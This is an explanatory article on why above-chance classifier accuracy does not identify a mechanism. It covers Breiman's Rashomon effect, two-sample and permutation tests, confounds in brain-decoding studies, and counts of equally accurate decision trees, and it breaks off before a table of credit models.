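# Why above-chance classification accuracy does not identify the mechanism: the problem of many equally good models

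## Classifiers, accuracy and three meanings of "mechanism"

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of several classes based on its measured properties. Examples include spam filters, diagnostic tests and the programs neuroscientists use to work out from a brain recording which picture a person was looking at. When a classifier reliably gets more cases right than guessing would, its inputs carry some information about the classes. People usually also want to know the mechanism behind the score, but accuracy is a poor guide to it because many different rules can reach the same score by using different properties of the cases. This is an old problem in statistics, and it now arises wherever people use a predictive model to explain something, including in medicine, credit scoring, brain research and the study of artificial neural networks.

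### Measuring a classifier

Rafalab's *Evaluation metrics*, a chapter of an online data science textbook, begins with the task of predicting a student's sex from height. Height is a feature, a measured property that a classifier may use, and sex is the label, the correct class of each case. The rule "male if taller than 64 inches" is a classifier, and changing the cut-off to 62 or 70 inches gives another classifier of the same form. All the rules of that form make up a function class, the set from which a learning procedure chooses. Most function classes used in practice are far larger, such as all linear rules on a hundred features or all decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) up to a given depth.

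To choose among rules, a procedure needs a price for mistakes, which statisticians call the loss. The simplest is the zero-one loss: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, write the average loss of a rule $f$ over $n$ cases, with features $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(y_i,f(x_i)).$$

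With the zero-one loss this is just the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is one minus it. Learning means searching the function class for a rule that makes the average loss small. (Many procedures minimise a smoother loss instead, because the zero-one loss has no useful slope for an optimiser to follow, and researchers compute the accuracy afterwards.)

A rule can fit accidents of its training data, the cases used to choose it. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on test data, which are labelled cases that were not used to choose the rule. In the height example, a cut-off of 64 inches was the most accurate of ten on the training half of the students, at 85%, but its accuracy on the test half was 80.4%. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that such a score is a fair estimate of the error to expect on new cases only if the test cases are independent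 of the model, are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, and are numerous enough. Even then, the estimate applies only to that learning problem, and researchers who draw a broader conclusion must defend the further assumptions it requires.

Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. The chance level is the accuracy expected of a rule whose answers are unrelated to the labels. Tossing a coin for each student gave 51%. But about 77% of the test students were men, so always answering "male" would have scored 77% without using height, which makes 80.4% less impressive. The 64-inch rule recognised only 48 of the 119 women. The chance level depends on how common the classes are, and 50% is the right figure only when there are two equally common classes.

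### One word, three questions

The time stamps on the same students' questionnaires show which students answered during a lecture and which answered online, and this feature also predicts sex. Suppose somebody trains a classifier on both features, reports that it beats chance, and is then asked for the mechanism. The question could mean at least three things.

The question could be about which features the model relies on, meaning how much its performance depends on each one. The answer might be height, the way the student answered, or a mixture of the two. The question could also be about the model's internal computation. A program that uses height alone might compare it with 64, look it up in a stored table, or pass it through a neural network that gives the same answer as the other two methods at every height. Or the question could be about the processes in the population that made men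 taller on average and led men and women to sign up for the lecture and the online course in different proportions.

Knowing that the model uses height explains nothing about human growth, and we couldn't learn from a complete biology of growth whether this model uses height or the lecture hall. The two questions about the model, which features it uses and what program it runs, are more closely related. Someone who had the data and could read the whole program could work out which features matter to its performance, but they couldn't work out the program from a list of features.

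Different fields use "mechanism" for different things. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) applies "mechanisms" to a network's internal representations and computations. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the field's name to causal mechanisms, a notion with a long history in philosophy and psychology. These two uses are fairly compatible, because a network's computation is a causal process, and researchers can interfere with it and watch what changes. But that process is inside the model, and scientists who train a model on patient or weather records mostly want to understand the patients or the weather. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) criticizes current interpretation methods for conflating the goal of understanding the model with that of understanding the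 phenomenon it models.

Mistaking a predictor for a cause would be harmful in criminal justice. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that models of reoffending use past crimes to predict future ones, though in her view the past crimes do not cause the future ones. A model may be right to rely heavily on the criminal record for prediction, but it would not follow that erasing the record changes what the person does next.

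### Two cues and three rules

A small invented example shows the problem exactly. Two classes, 0 and 1, are equally common. Each case has two cues, each also 0 or 1, and each cue matches the label 70% of the time. Within each class, whether one cue matches the label is independent of whether the other does.

Rule A answers with cue 1, and Rule B answers with cue 2. Rule C gives the shared answer when the cues agree and tosses a coin when they differ. The table splits all cases by which cues match the label and shows how much each kind of case adds to each rule's accuracy.

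| Cues that match the label | Share of cases | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Cue 1 only | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Cue 2 only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

All three rules score 70%, well above the chance level of 50%. Rule C's accuracy is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. Rules A and B give different answers exactly when the cues differ, which happens in 0.21 + 0.21 = 42% of cases. Two people using A and B could therefore report the same accuracy but disagree about nearly half of the individuals they classify.

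No rule based on these two cues can be more than 70% accurate. When the cues differ, the two classes are equally likely, so any answer is right half the time. A rule that follows cue 1 in a fraction $p$ of the disagreements and cue 2 in the rest has accuracy $0.49 + 0.21p + 0.21(1-p) = 0.70$. This holds for every $p$ from 0 to 1, so a continuum of rules reaches the maximum. A rule that always predicts class 1 when the cues differ is also 70% accurate.

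More data of the same kind does not help either, because A and B have the same true accuracy. In a sample of 100 test cases, one of them will usually be ahead by chance, since the gap between their observed accuracies has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 10,000 cases the standard deviation falls to 0.65 points, and the gap keeps shrinking towards zero as more cases are added. A procedure that keeps whichever rule did better on the sample is therefore choosing by luck. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) distinguishes ties that come from small or noisy samples, which more data will break, from ties built into the problem, such as the one between A and B, which persist until someone adds a different kind of data or an extra assumption.

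The example also shows how the three questions differ. A and B rely on different features. Rule C relies on both, but its description does not specify how a program computes the answer. A program could compare the cues and toss a coin only if they differ, or it could toss a coin at the start to pick one cue and ignore the other. Both programs give the same answers with the same probabilities. The process that links the cues and the label could also vary. The label might cause both cues (a fork), as an illness causes two symptoms, or cue 1 might cause the label, which then causes cue 2 (a chain), as an infection causes an illness and the illness causes a fever. With the numbers set as above, the two arrangements produce identical data. Parikh notes that, in general, observation alone cannot distinguish such a fork from such a chain. However, removing cue 1 at its source would prevent some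 illness in the chain and none in the fork.

### Breiman and the name "Rashomon"

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). One culture assumes a form for the process that generated the data and estimates its parameters. The other treats that process as unknown and judges an algorithm by its predictive accuracy. Breiman favored the second, and he used the multiplicity of good models to argue against the first. If two statisticians fit different models to the same data and both models pass the standard checks, they will reach different conclusions about nature. Breiman warned that conclusions from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

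Breiman took the name "Rashomon Effect" from *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four people witness a violent incident and later report the same facts in court but give very different accounts of what happened. He used it to mean that a function class often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. Later writers defined the Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within a stated tolerance of the best model's. Breiman did not claim to be the first to notice the effect, and quoted a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder wrote that data often support several models almost equally.

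His easiest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. The five can be chosen in about 140,000 ways, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. With decision trees, he found that deleting a random 2 or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and counted 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

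Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, reported in a comment published with the paper that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all did equally well on the test sample. He also proposed that for any accurate model in which some variable matters, there is an equally accurate one without it. He called this a theorem, half in jest, but it is a generalisation from experience. It would fail wherever a single variable carries information that no combination of the others can replace.

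Breiman's paper contains something close to a real two-cue case. The data describe 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. A random forest, which lets many decision trees vote, had an error rate of 14.3% with only variable 12 and the same rate with only variable 17. Giving it both did no better. The two variables are highly correlated, so they are near-duplicates, unlike cues that err independently. Their equal accuracy also depended on the function class. In logistic regression, a linear method, the error rate was 15.7% with variable 12 alone and 19.3% with variable 17 alone. That difference amounts to only five or six of the 155 patients, so it is weak evidence.

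Despite his examples, Breiman thought that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying process, and the hepatitis data gave him some support. The two variables with the largest standardised coefficients in the logistic regression, 7 and 11, produced 22.9% errors when used alone, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone survives. This is good evidence that a weak model can point to the wrong variables, but much weaker evidence that a strong model points to the right ones. In the two-cue example, even the best possible accuracy does not settle the choice. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, Alexander D'Amour (2021) reconsidered Breiman's view after two decades of progress in machine learning. He wrote that the multiplicity had not faded as models became more accurate, as one might have expected, because the gains had come from ever larger function classes,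 which offered many more ways to predict well.

Breiman suggested aggregating the competing models as one possible fix. This often works for prediction: in a study of toxic chemicals that he cites, a combination of many small logistic regressions was more accurate and more stable than a single one. It is less useful for finding a mechanism. D'Amour compares it to averaging contradictory causal models that fit the data equally well, which rarely gives the right answer. In the two-cue example, letting A and B vote and tossing a coin when they disagree produces rule C, which scores 70%, the same as A and B, and relies on both cues even if the process of interest depends on only one.

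## What an above-chance score establishes

Breiman's random forests on the hepatitis data and the rules in the two-cue example all beat chance, but their scores did not identify which variables mattered. We should expect this, because finding that a classifier did significantly better than chance means rejecting a hypothesis of statistical independence, and that hypothesis is not about particular features or mechanisms.

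### The null hypothesis

Write $X$ for all the features of a case taken together and $Y$ for its label. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is

$$H_0:\quad P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y),$$

which means that knowing the features of a case tells you nothing about its label. With two classes, this is the same as $P=Q$, where $P$ is the distribution of the features in class 0 and $Q$ their distribution in class 1. Statisticians call a test of $P=Q$ a two-sample test. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, point out that analysts who train a classifier and compare its accuracy with guessing are implicitly running one.

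This hypothesis concerns the features as a single block. If it is false, some feature or combination of features is associated with the label, but the hypothesis does not specify which, and it has no term for what the classifier did with the features. It is also symmetric in $X$ and $Y$, so rejecting it does not establish whether the features cause the label, the label causes the features, or something else causes both.

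### Computing a p-value

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the simplest version. The researcher pools the two samples, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and counts its correct answers on the rest. If $P=Q$ and the classes are equally common, each answer on a test case is as good as a coin toss, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. For 60 correct answers out of 100,

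$$P(\text{60 or more correct})=\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100}\approx 0.028.$$

A classifier that guesses at random between two classes would get at least 60 of 100 test cases right about three times in a hundred. This is the one-sided p-value, and most researchers would call it significant, since the usual threshold is 0.05. The calculation uses only the number of test cases and the number of correct answers, so a rule that uses one feature and a neural network that uses ten thousand get the same p-value if both score 60 out of 100.

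A permutation test replaces the binomial formula with a simulation that uses the researcher's own data:

1. Train the classifier and record its accuracy on the test cases, say 60%.
2. Shuffle the labels among all the cases and leave the features alone. Each class keeps its size, but any remaining link between features and labels is accidental.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the training, and record the new accuracy.
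4. Do this many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffled runs that reached at least 60%, add one for the real run, and divide by 1,000. If 27 shuffled runs got that far, the p-value is 28/1,000, or 0.028.

If features and labels are independent, the real pairing is one of many equally likely pairings, so its score is unlikely to be among the highest. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) defines an ideal permutation test that uses every possible ordering of the cases. There are far too many orderings to try in practice, so researchers use a random selection.

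Ramdas and colleagues compare the retraining in step 3 with the shortcut of training once and then shuffling only the test data. The shortcut tests whether one particular classifier differs from chance, while retraining tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier that does. They prefer retraining because the null hypothesis is about the data.

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) also describes a test that shuffles each feature's values separately within each class. This keeps each feature's own relation to the label but breaks the relations between features, so a drop in accuracy shows that the classifier used those relations. The test would not distinguish the three rules in the two-cue example, because the cues err independently within each class and all three rules would stay at 70%.

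### How far apart the classes are

Accuracy also gives a lower limit on how much the two classes differ. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For features with separate possible values $x$ it equals

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. When the classes are equally common, the best possible rule picks, for each $x$, the class in which $x$ is more probable. Its accuracy is therefore

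$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\big(P(x),Q(x)\big)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{P(x)+Q(x)+|P(x)-Q(x)|}{2}=\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

Nielsen (2014) derives the same identity for the error rate, and a version for unequal classes, in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*. In the two-cue example, the distance is 0.4, which gives the ceiling of 70%.

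The formula also implies that if any rule has a true accuracy of $a$, the distance is at least $2a-1$. A true accuracy of 60% therefore means a distance of at least 0.2. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, interpret the distance as the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and they give a lower bound that allows for sampling error. If the 60 correct answers out of 100 were 30 out of 50 in each class, their lower bound is only 0.04 with about 95% confidence, even though the score is significantly above chance.

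The distance is a sum over everything that could be observed, and the total doesn't show which terms contributed to it. Two classes can differ in their averages, in their spread or in the way their features vary together. Lopez-Paz and Oquab had classifiers distinguish draws from a normal distribution and a Student's t distribution, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. Only the shapes of the distributions differed, but a small neural network did nearly as well as the best specialised test. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction across the human ventral visual pathway* warns that a linear classifier can also separate two conditions in brain scans because the noise is correlated differently in each condition, even if the average patterns are identical.

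With enough data, the difference can also be trivial. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed using classifiers for two-sample tests. Michel and Näf repeat his remark that two real samples hardly ever come from exactly the same distribution, so a sufficiently flexible classifier with enough data will always reject the null hypothesis. An accuracy of 50.5% on 100,000 test cases has a p-value below 0.001, yet it could come from a distance of just 0.01 between the two distributions.

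### Small samples and leakage

The simplest mistake is to treat any score above 50% as a success without testing whether chance could explain it. Etienne Combrisson and Karim Jerbi (2015) generated random data to stand in for brain activity, split it arbitrarily into two classes and trained three common kinds of classifier on it. As the blogger Neuroskeptic recounts in *Machine Learning: Exceeding Chance Level By Chance*, the scores regularly exceeded 50% when samples were small. According to *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, they went as high as 70%.

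Under the binomial formula, a guesser's accuracy on $n$ two-class test cases has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 cases and 11 points for 20. Getting 14 out of 20 right (70%) has a p-value of about 0.058, so it is weaker evidence than getting 60 out of 100 right. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* uses thresholds from Combrisson and Jerbi, under which accuracy on 200 test cases has to exceed 56% to be significant at the 0.05 level and 61% at the 0.001 level. The paper also gives 100 cases as the minimum for the binomial formula to agree well with a permutation test. These thresholds apply to a single test, but a researcher who tries 20 independent analyses of pure noise has a 64% chance that at least one passes at the 0.05 level.

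Leakage, where information about the test labels gets into the training, is harder to notice. In the extreme case, the researcher tests on the training data, and a rule that has memorised every case scores 100% on noise. More often, the researcher uses all the data to choose the most promising features and only then splits off a test set. Among thousands of meaningless features, a few will match the labels by accident, and because the test cases helped to choose them, they will match the test labels too.

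A permutation test accounts for this inflation if the researcher repeats every step on the shuffled data, including the choice of features, because the shuffled scores then rise as well. The p-value remains valid even though the accuracy is too high. Ramdas and colleagues consider the extreme case of testing on the training data, and conjecture that such a test would still be worse at detecting real differences than one with separate training and test data. If the researcher shuffles only at the last step, the real score is inflated but the shuffled scores aren't, so noise will look significant.

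Shuffling labels does not correct for every leak between training and test data. Suppose a study has ten recordings from each of 20 patients and splits the recordings at random. A classifier can then learn to identify individual patients and associate each with a diagnosis. When the labels of single recordings are shuffled, a patient's recordings no longer share a label, so identifying the patient no longer helps. The real score therefore exceeds the shuffled scores, even though the classifier may have learned nothing about the disease. Keeping all of a patient's recordings on one side of the split and shuffling diagnoses between whole patients prevents this.

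### From one person to a group

Brain researchers usually train a separate classifier for each participant and then use a t-test, a standard test on averages, to see whether the mean accuracy is above chance. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes argue in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (2015) that this test supports a much weaker conclusion than researchers have drawn from it.

A significant group average supports a weaker conclusion for classification accuracy than for activation, the strength of the response in some brain area. The difference in activation between two conditions can be positive in one person and negative in another, so an average of zero is compatible with large individual differences, and a significant average supports a conclusion about people in general. An estimated accuracy can fall below chance through bad luck, but the true accuracy can't, because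 it reflects an amount of information, which can't be negative. (This argument excludes studies that train on one pair of conditions and test on another, where true accuracy might be below chance.) If nobody's true accuracy is below 50%, the population average can be 50% only if everybody's is exactly 50%. Rejecting that hypothesis means only that some people's brain data carry information about the condition.

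Their simulations support this. When they gave people random activation differences that averaged zero, the t-test on accuracies was more likely to give a significant result the more people differed. When they gave a fixed effect to only a fraction of the population, the test could still have a high probability of giving a significant result, even if that fraction was small.

Allefeld and colleagues propose estimating the prevalence of the effect instead. Take the lowest accuracy among $N$ participants, and let $p$ be the probability that one person with no effect would score at least that high. If nobody has an effect, the probability that all $N$ do so is $p^N$. If at most a share $\gamma_0$ of the population has one, it is no more than

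$$\big[(1-\gamma_0)\,p+\gamma_0\big]^N,$$

because the people with an effect reach that score with probability 1 at best. Suppose there are 20 participants and $p=0.8$. The probability under "nobody has an effect" is $0.8^{20}\approx0.012$, so the researcher can reject that. Under "at most half have one" the bound is $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$, so the data don't show that the effect is present in most people. The highest prevalence they rule out at the 0.05 level is about 30%.

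Even a high prevalence would not show that people share the same pattern. As Mindwise's *The blessing and the curse of classifying neuroimaging data* explains, each person's classifier may succeed using signals that have little in common with anyone else's. Training on some participants and testing on others directly tests for a shared pattern, but Allefeld and colleagues note that this often fails just because brains don't align precisely. The t-test is still in use, and *Decoding event-related potentials*, a 2025 study of an energy supplement, used a permutation version of it to compare group averages with chance. Such a result can show that information is present in at least one person, which may be enough for some purposes.

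### Confounds

A confound is a property that varies with the label and can produce above-chance accuracy without the property of interest. The test is still valid when there is a confound, because it correctly detects that the features and the label are dependent, but the dependence comes from something the researcher didn't mean to study.

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) showed in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* that decoding studies let in confounds that older methods remove. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *fMRI*, a commentary on their paper, illustrates the problem with people who imagine apples and bananas in a brain scanner. Some find apples harder to imagine and others bananas, so on average the tasks are equally difficult. In a conventional analysis, an area that responds to effort shows a positive difference in some people and a negative one in others, and these cancel in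 the group average. Classification accuracy doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, so averaging it across people doesn't cancel the effect. Each person's classifier can succeed using effort alone, and the group result then looks like a discovery about how the brain represents fruit.

Todd and colleagues' own data came from two tasks of equal average difficulty. Classifiers could identify which task rule a person was following from activity in several brain areas, but not after the researchers controlled for each person's reaction times, a rough measure of difficulty. They objected only to claims that a brain region represents a particular kind of information, not to claims that its activity predicts behaviour.

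It is unclear how much of the literature this undermines. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, applied similar corrections to another rule-decoding data set and found that reaction time made a negligible difference. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found that correcting for a confound by subtracting its estimated effect from the data makes accuracy too low unless the researcher estimates that effect from the training data alone.

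Researchers can design an experiment to remove a confound, but only if they have noticed it. In *Is Brain Activity during Action Observation Modulated by the Perceived Fairness of the Actor?*, participants watched people who had treated them fairly or unfairly. Each participant always saw the fair person in the same colour shirt, so a classifier trained on that participant alone could have succeeded by using shirt colour. The researchers varied the colours between participants, then trained the classifier on some participants and tested it on the others, which made colour useless as a cue.

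### What a score can rule out

Accuracy does exclude some explanations, because throwing away information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Michel and Näf state this as an inequality: for any function $\rho$ that turns the features into a single number,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\rho P,\rho Q)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where $\rho P$ and $\rho Q$ are the distributions of that number in the two classes. The same holds for dropping features. Let $S$ be a set of features, and suppose the best possible rule that uses only $S$ is right 70% of the time. Then every rule restricted to $S$, however complicated, has a true accuracy of 70% or less. If a model reliably scores 85% on cases from the same population, it must be using something outside $S$. Even 100 test cases would be fairly convincing, since a rule with a true accuracy of 70% gets 85 or more of them right less than once in a thousand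 tries.

A score of 62% doesn't show which features the model uses. It might be using $S$ badly, using other features entirely, or doing some mixture of the two. A score of exactly 70% doesn't settle the question either. A score of 85% rules out only that the model uses $S$ alone. It doesn't show what else the model uses, which could be a confound or a leak, or whether the model uses $S$ at all.

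The 70% also has to be a real ceiling, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach using $S$, but researchers usually have only the score that one classifier reached. In the hepatitis data, a random forest did better than logistic regression when both used variable 17 alone. Someone who took the regression's score as the ceiling would have wrongly concluded that the forest was using another variable. If $S$ consists of a few features with a few values each, a researcher with enough data can calculate the ceiling by tabulating the class frequencies for every combination of values. For images or brain recordings, this isn't feasible without further assumptions.

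The argument is useful against a known confound. If a brain signal differed between two conditions only because of reaction time, it couldn't predict the condition better than reaction time does. So if reaction times allow at most 55% accuracy and the brain signal reaches 70%, reaction time can't be the only reason the signal differs. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* reports a related check. Its classifiers distinguished thinking about oneself from thinking about someone else with 63.14% accuracy, but distinguished slow from fast blocks of trials with only 51.71%, which was not significantly above chance. This makes reaction time an unlikely explanation, though a failure to decode is weaker evidence than a ceiling on accuracy.

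Even high accuracy doesn't show that a model has found the mechanism. A higher score does exclude more explanations, because fewer sets of features can reach it. It also limits how often models can disagree. Two rules for two classes disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so two rules with 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of cases. But accuracy can't distinguish between two features that carry the same information. If the unfair person in the fairness study had worn a red shirt for every participant, a program that watched the videos could have been right every time using either the person's conduct or the shirt. Both rules would score 100% and agree on every case until someone changed the shirts. High accuracy identifies the features a model uses only to the extent that the alternatives can't reach the same score, which researchers have to establish separately. Even then,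 it doesn't show how the program computes its answers or how the features came to be related to the label.

### Scores at chance

A score at chance is even less informative about what the data contain, because the test may have been too small to detect a real effect. A classifier whose true accuracy is 55% has about a 26% chance of reaching significance with 100 test cases and about a 94% chance with 1,000, by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation. Accuracy is also a fairly insensitive statistic, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes, because part of the data has to be used for training and each answer counts only as right or wrong. Ramdas and colleagues studied this loss of sensitivity for a standard linear classifier on normally distributed data with known covariance. Their formulas imply that when the signal is weak, the accuracy test needs about 2.5 times as many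 cases as the best possible test.

The classifier may also be unable to use the information. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two coin tosses differ. Each toss alone is independent of the label, so any rule that uses only one toss is right 50% of the time, even though the two tosses together determine the label. Logistic regression on both tosses also fails, because with plenty of data it ends up giving every case a probability of one half.

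When classes differ in size, a feature can carry information about the class without helping any classifier beat the accuracy of always guessing the larger class. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a symptom occurs in 20% of them and in 10% of everyone else. The symptom carries information about the disease, but among 1,000 people, 20 with the symptom are ill and 90 are not, so "healthy" is the more accurate prediction even for people with the symptom. No rule based on the symptom can beat the 90% accuracy of predicting "healthy" for everyone.

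Whether a classifier's accuracy is significantly above chance can also depend on the cut-off. Michel and Näf drew 10,000 cases from each of two distributions, identical except that 1% of the second sample came from a shifted cluster. A random forest with the usual cut-off, which assigns a case to the second class if its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, was right 49.9% of the time (p = 0.65). With a cut-off of 0.7, it assigned only 88 cases to the second class, and 75 of them belonged there. Overall accuracy was only 50.3%, but the p-value fell to 0.0009. Trying several cut-offs on the same test data raises the chance of a false positive unless the test corrects for it.

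A failure to decode is more informative when the same method works on something comparable. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* found that classifiers could use electrical recordings from the scalp to distinguish several kinds of picture, but not to determine whether a picture showed someone in pain. The success with other pictures makes a general fault in the equipment or analysis less likely. A follow-up, *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, found that classifiers again did no better than chance on external validation samples when people viewed the pictures actively. The two studies are decent evidence that these classifiers can't extract the difference from such recordings. The brain could still register the difference in a form that electrodes on the scalp don't pick up.

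## Sets of equally accurate models

An accuracy score excludes only the rules that could not have reached it. Since Breiman's paper, researchers have precisely defined the set of rules that remain. For some kinds of model, they have listed every member of that set, so they can measure how much equally accurate models differ.

### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Let $F$ be a function class, $L(f)$ the average loss of a rule $f$ on the data, and $L^*$ the lowest average loss of any rule in $F$. For a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the Rashomon set is

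$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F : L(f)\le L^*+\varepsilon\}.$$

With the zero-one loss and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it contains every rule whose accuracy is no more than one percentage point below the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the function class that belongs to the set:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{|R(\varepsilon)|}{|F|}.$$

If the class is finite, the bars denote the number of rules. A class with continuous parameters contains infinitely many rules, so the analyst has to measure a volume instead. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) weights that volume by a prior distribution over functions. The ratio is then the probability that a rule drawn from the prior is a good one, and it depends on the analyst's choice of prior.

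In the two-cue example, a deterministic rule answers 0 or 1 for each of the four combinations of cues, so there are $2^4=16$ such rules. Four of them score 70%. These four all give the shared answer when the cues agree, and differ only in how they answer the two combinations in which the cues disagree. Eight other rules score 50%, and the last four score 30%. The Rashomon ratio is therefore 4/16, or 25%, for any tolerance below 0.2.

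At a tolerance of 0.2, the eight rules that do no better than chance would join the set. Real data rarely have such a clear gap in accuracy, so the analyst has to choose the tolerance, $\varepsilon$. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, argue against a tolerance of zero, because a model that does slightly worse on the available data may do better on new cases. They suggest making $\varepsilon$ large enough that the set probably includes the model that will be most accurate on new cases, for example by computing a confidence interval for accuracy on new data.

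The ratio also depends on the function class. If we add a third cue to the example, a coin toss unrelated to anything else, there are $2^8=256$ rules, and 16 of them score 70%. The number of equally good rules has quadrupled, but the ratio has fallen from 25% to about 6%. Semenova and colleagues found a similar pattern in all 52 real data sets they tried, using decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree. At first, the best loss fell as the class grew, and the ratio rose or stayed about the same. Then the best loss stopped improving and the ratio shrank. A small ratio therefore doesn't show that good models are scarce, because the class may just contain a great many bad ones.

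Changing the loss can remove a tie. Suppose the rules in the two-cue example output probabilities, and the analyst scores them with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. One function then scores better than all others. It gives the shared answer a probability of about 84% when the cues agree, and gives each answer 50% when they differ. Its average loss is 0.541, compared with 0.611 for a rule that always gives cue 1's answer a probability of 70%. The best function relies on both cues equally, as rule C does, so breaking the tie this way has not revealed the mechanism.

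The choice of loss also matters in practice. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measured disagreement among near-optimal models in medicine, lending and criminal justice, and found that it varied considerably with the performance measure used to define "near-optimal". In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) propose requiring similar performance on several measures at once. Adding a requirement can only remove models, so the number of equally good models depends on how the analyst defines "good".

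### A trillion trees and four credit models

The most complete counts come from sparse decision trees, which have few leaves (end points that each give a prediction). Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, wrote the first program to list every near-optimal tree for real data. They score a tree by its error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf. With $\lambda=0.005$, an extra leaf improves the score only if it cuts the error rate by more than half a percentage point.

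Even with only ten yes-or-no features and a maximum depth of four, there are more than $9\times10^{20}$ possible trees. That is far too many to check one at a time, so the program builds trees in stages. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the best score the tree could reach if its unfinished parts made as few mistakes as the data permit. Some mistakes are unavoidable because cases with identical features can have different labels. If even the best score is outside the tolerance, the program discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could be built from it.

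One of the data sets was COMPAS, the records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published in its study of a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. With $\lambda=0.005$ and a tolerance of 15%, Xin and colleagues found about $10^{12}$ trees. The tolerance is a percentage of the best score, so if the best score were 0.35, trees scoring up to about 0.40 would qualify, and some of them could be five percentage points less accurate than the best tree. The count depends heavily on such settings. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows a Rashomon set of only 1,365 trees for the same data, made with the same program.

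The number of trees can also exceed the number of different patterns of predictions. A tree that splits on age and then on past offences can make the same predictions as one that splits in the opposite order, but the program counts them as two trees. Parikh therefore also lists a version of the Rashomon ratio that counts distinct patterns of predictions.

Ordinary methods would not have revealed how large these sets are. On the small Monk2 benchmark, a Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds, while the complete search found about 100 million near-optimal trees. Most trees from the sampling methods were not within the tolerance. An analyst who trains a few dozen models and finds them similar has therefore learned little about the rest of the set.

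Xin and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why Breiman's trees changed so much when he deleted a little data. If the best score on the full data is $s$ and a researcher deletes a share $k$ of the cases, the best tree for the remaining cases already scored within a fraction $2k/s$ of $s$ on the full data. With $s=0.35$ and $k=0.02$, that is about 11%. The deletion therefore changes which of the existing good trees ranks first, rather than creating a new one.

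Very different kinds of model can also perform equally well. Rudin and colleagues trained several to predict who would default on a loan, using data from the credit-scoring company FICO with 23 features per applicant. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The other columns each show how much the model's loss rose when they scrambled the values of one feature.

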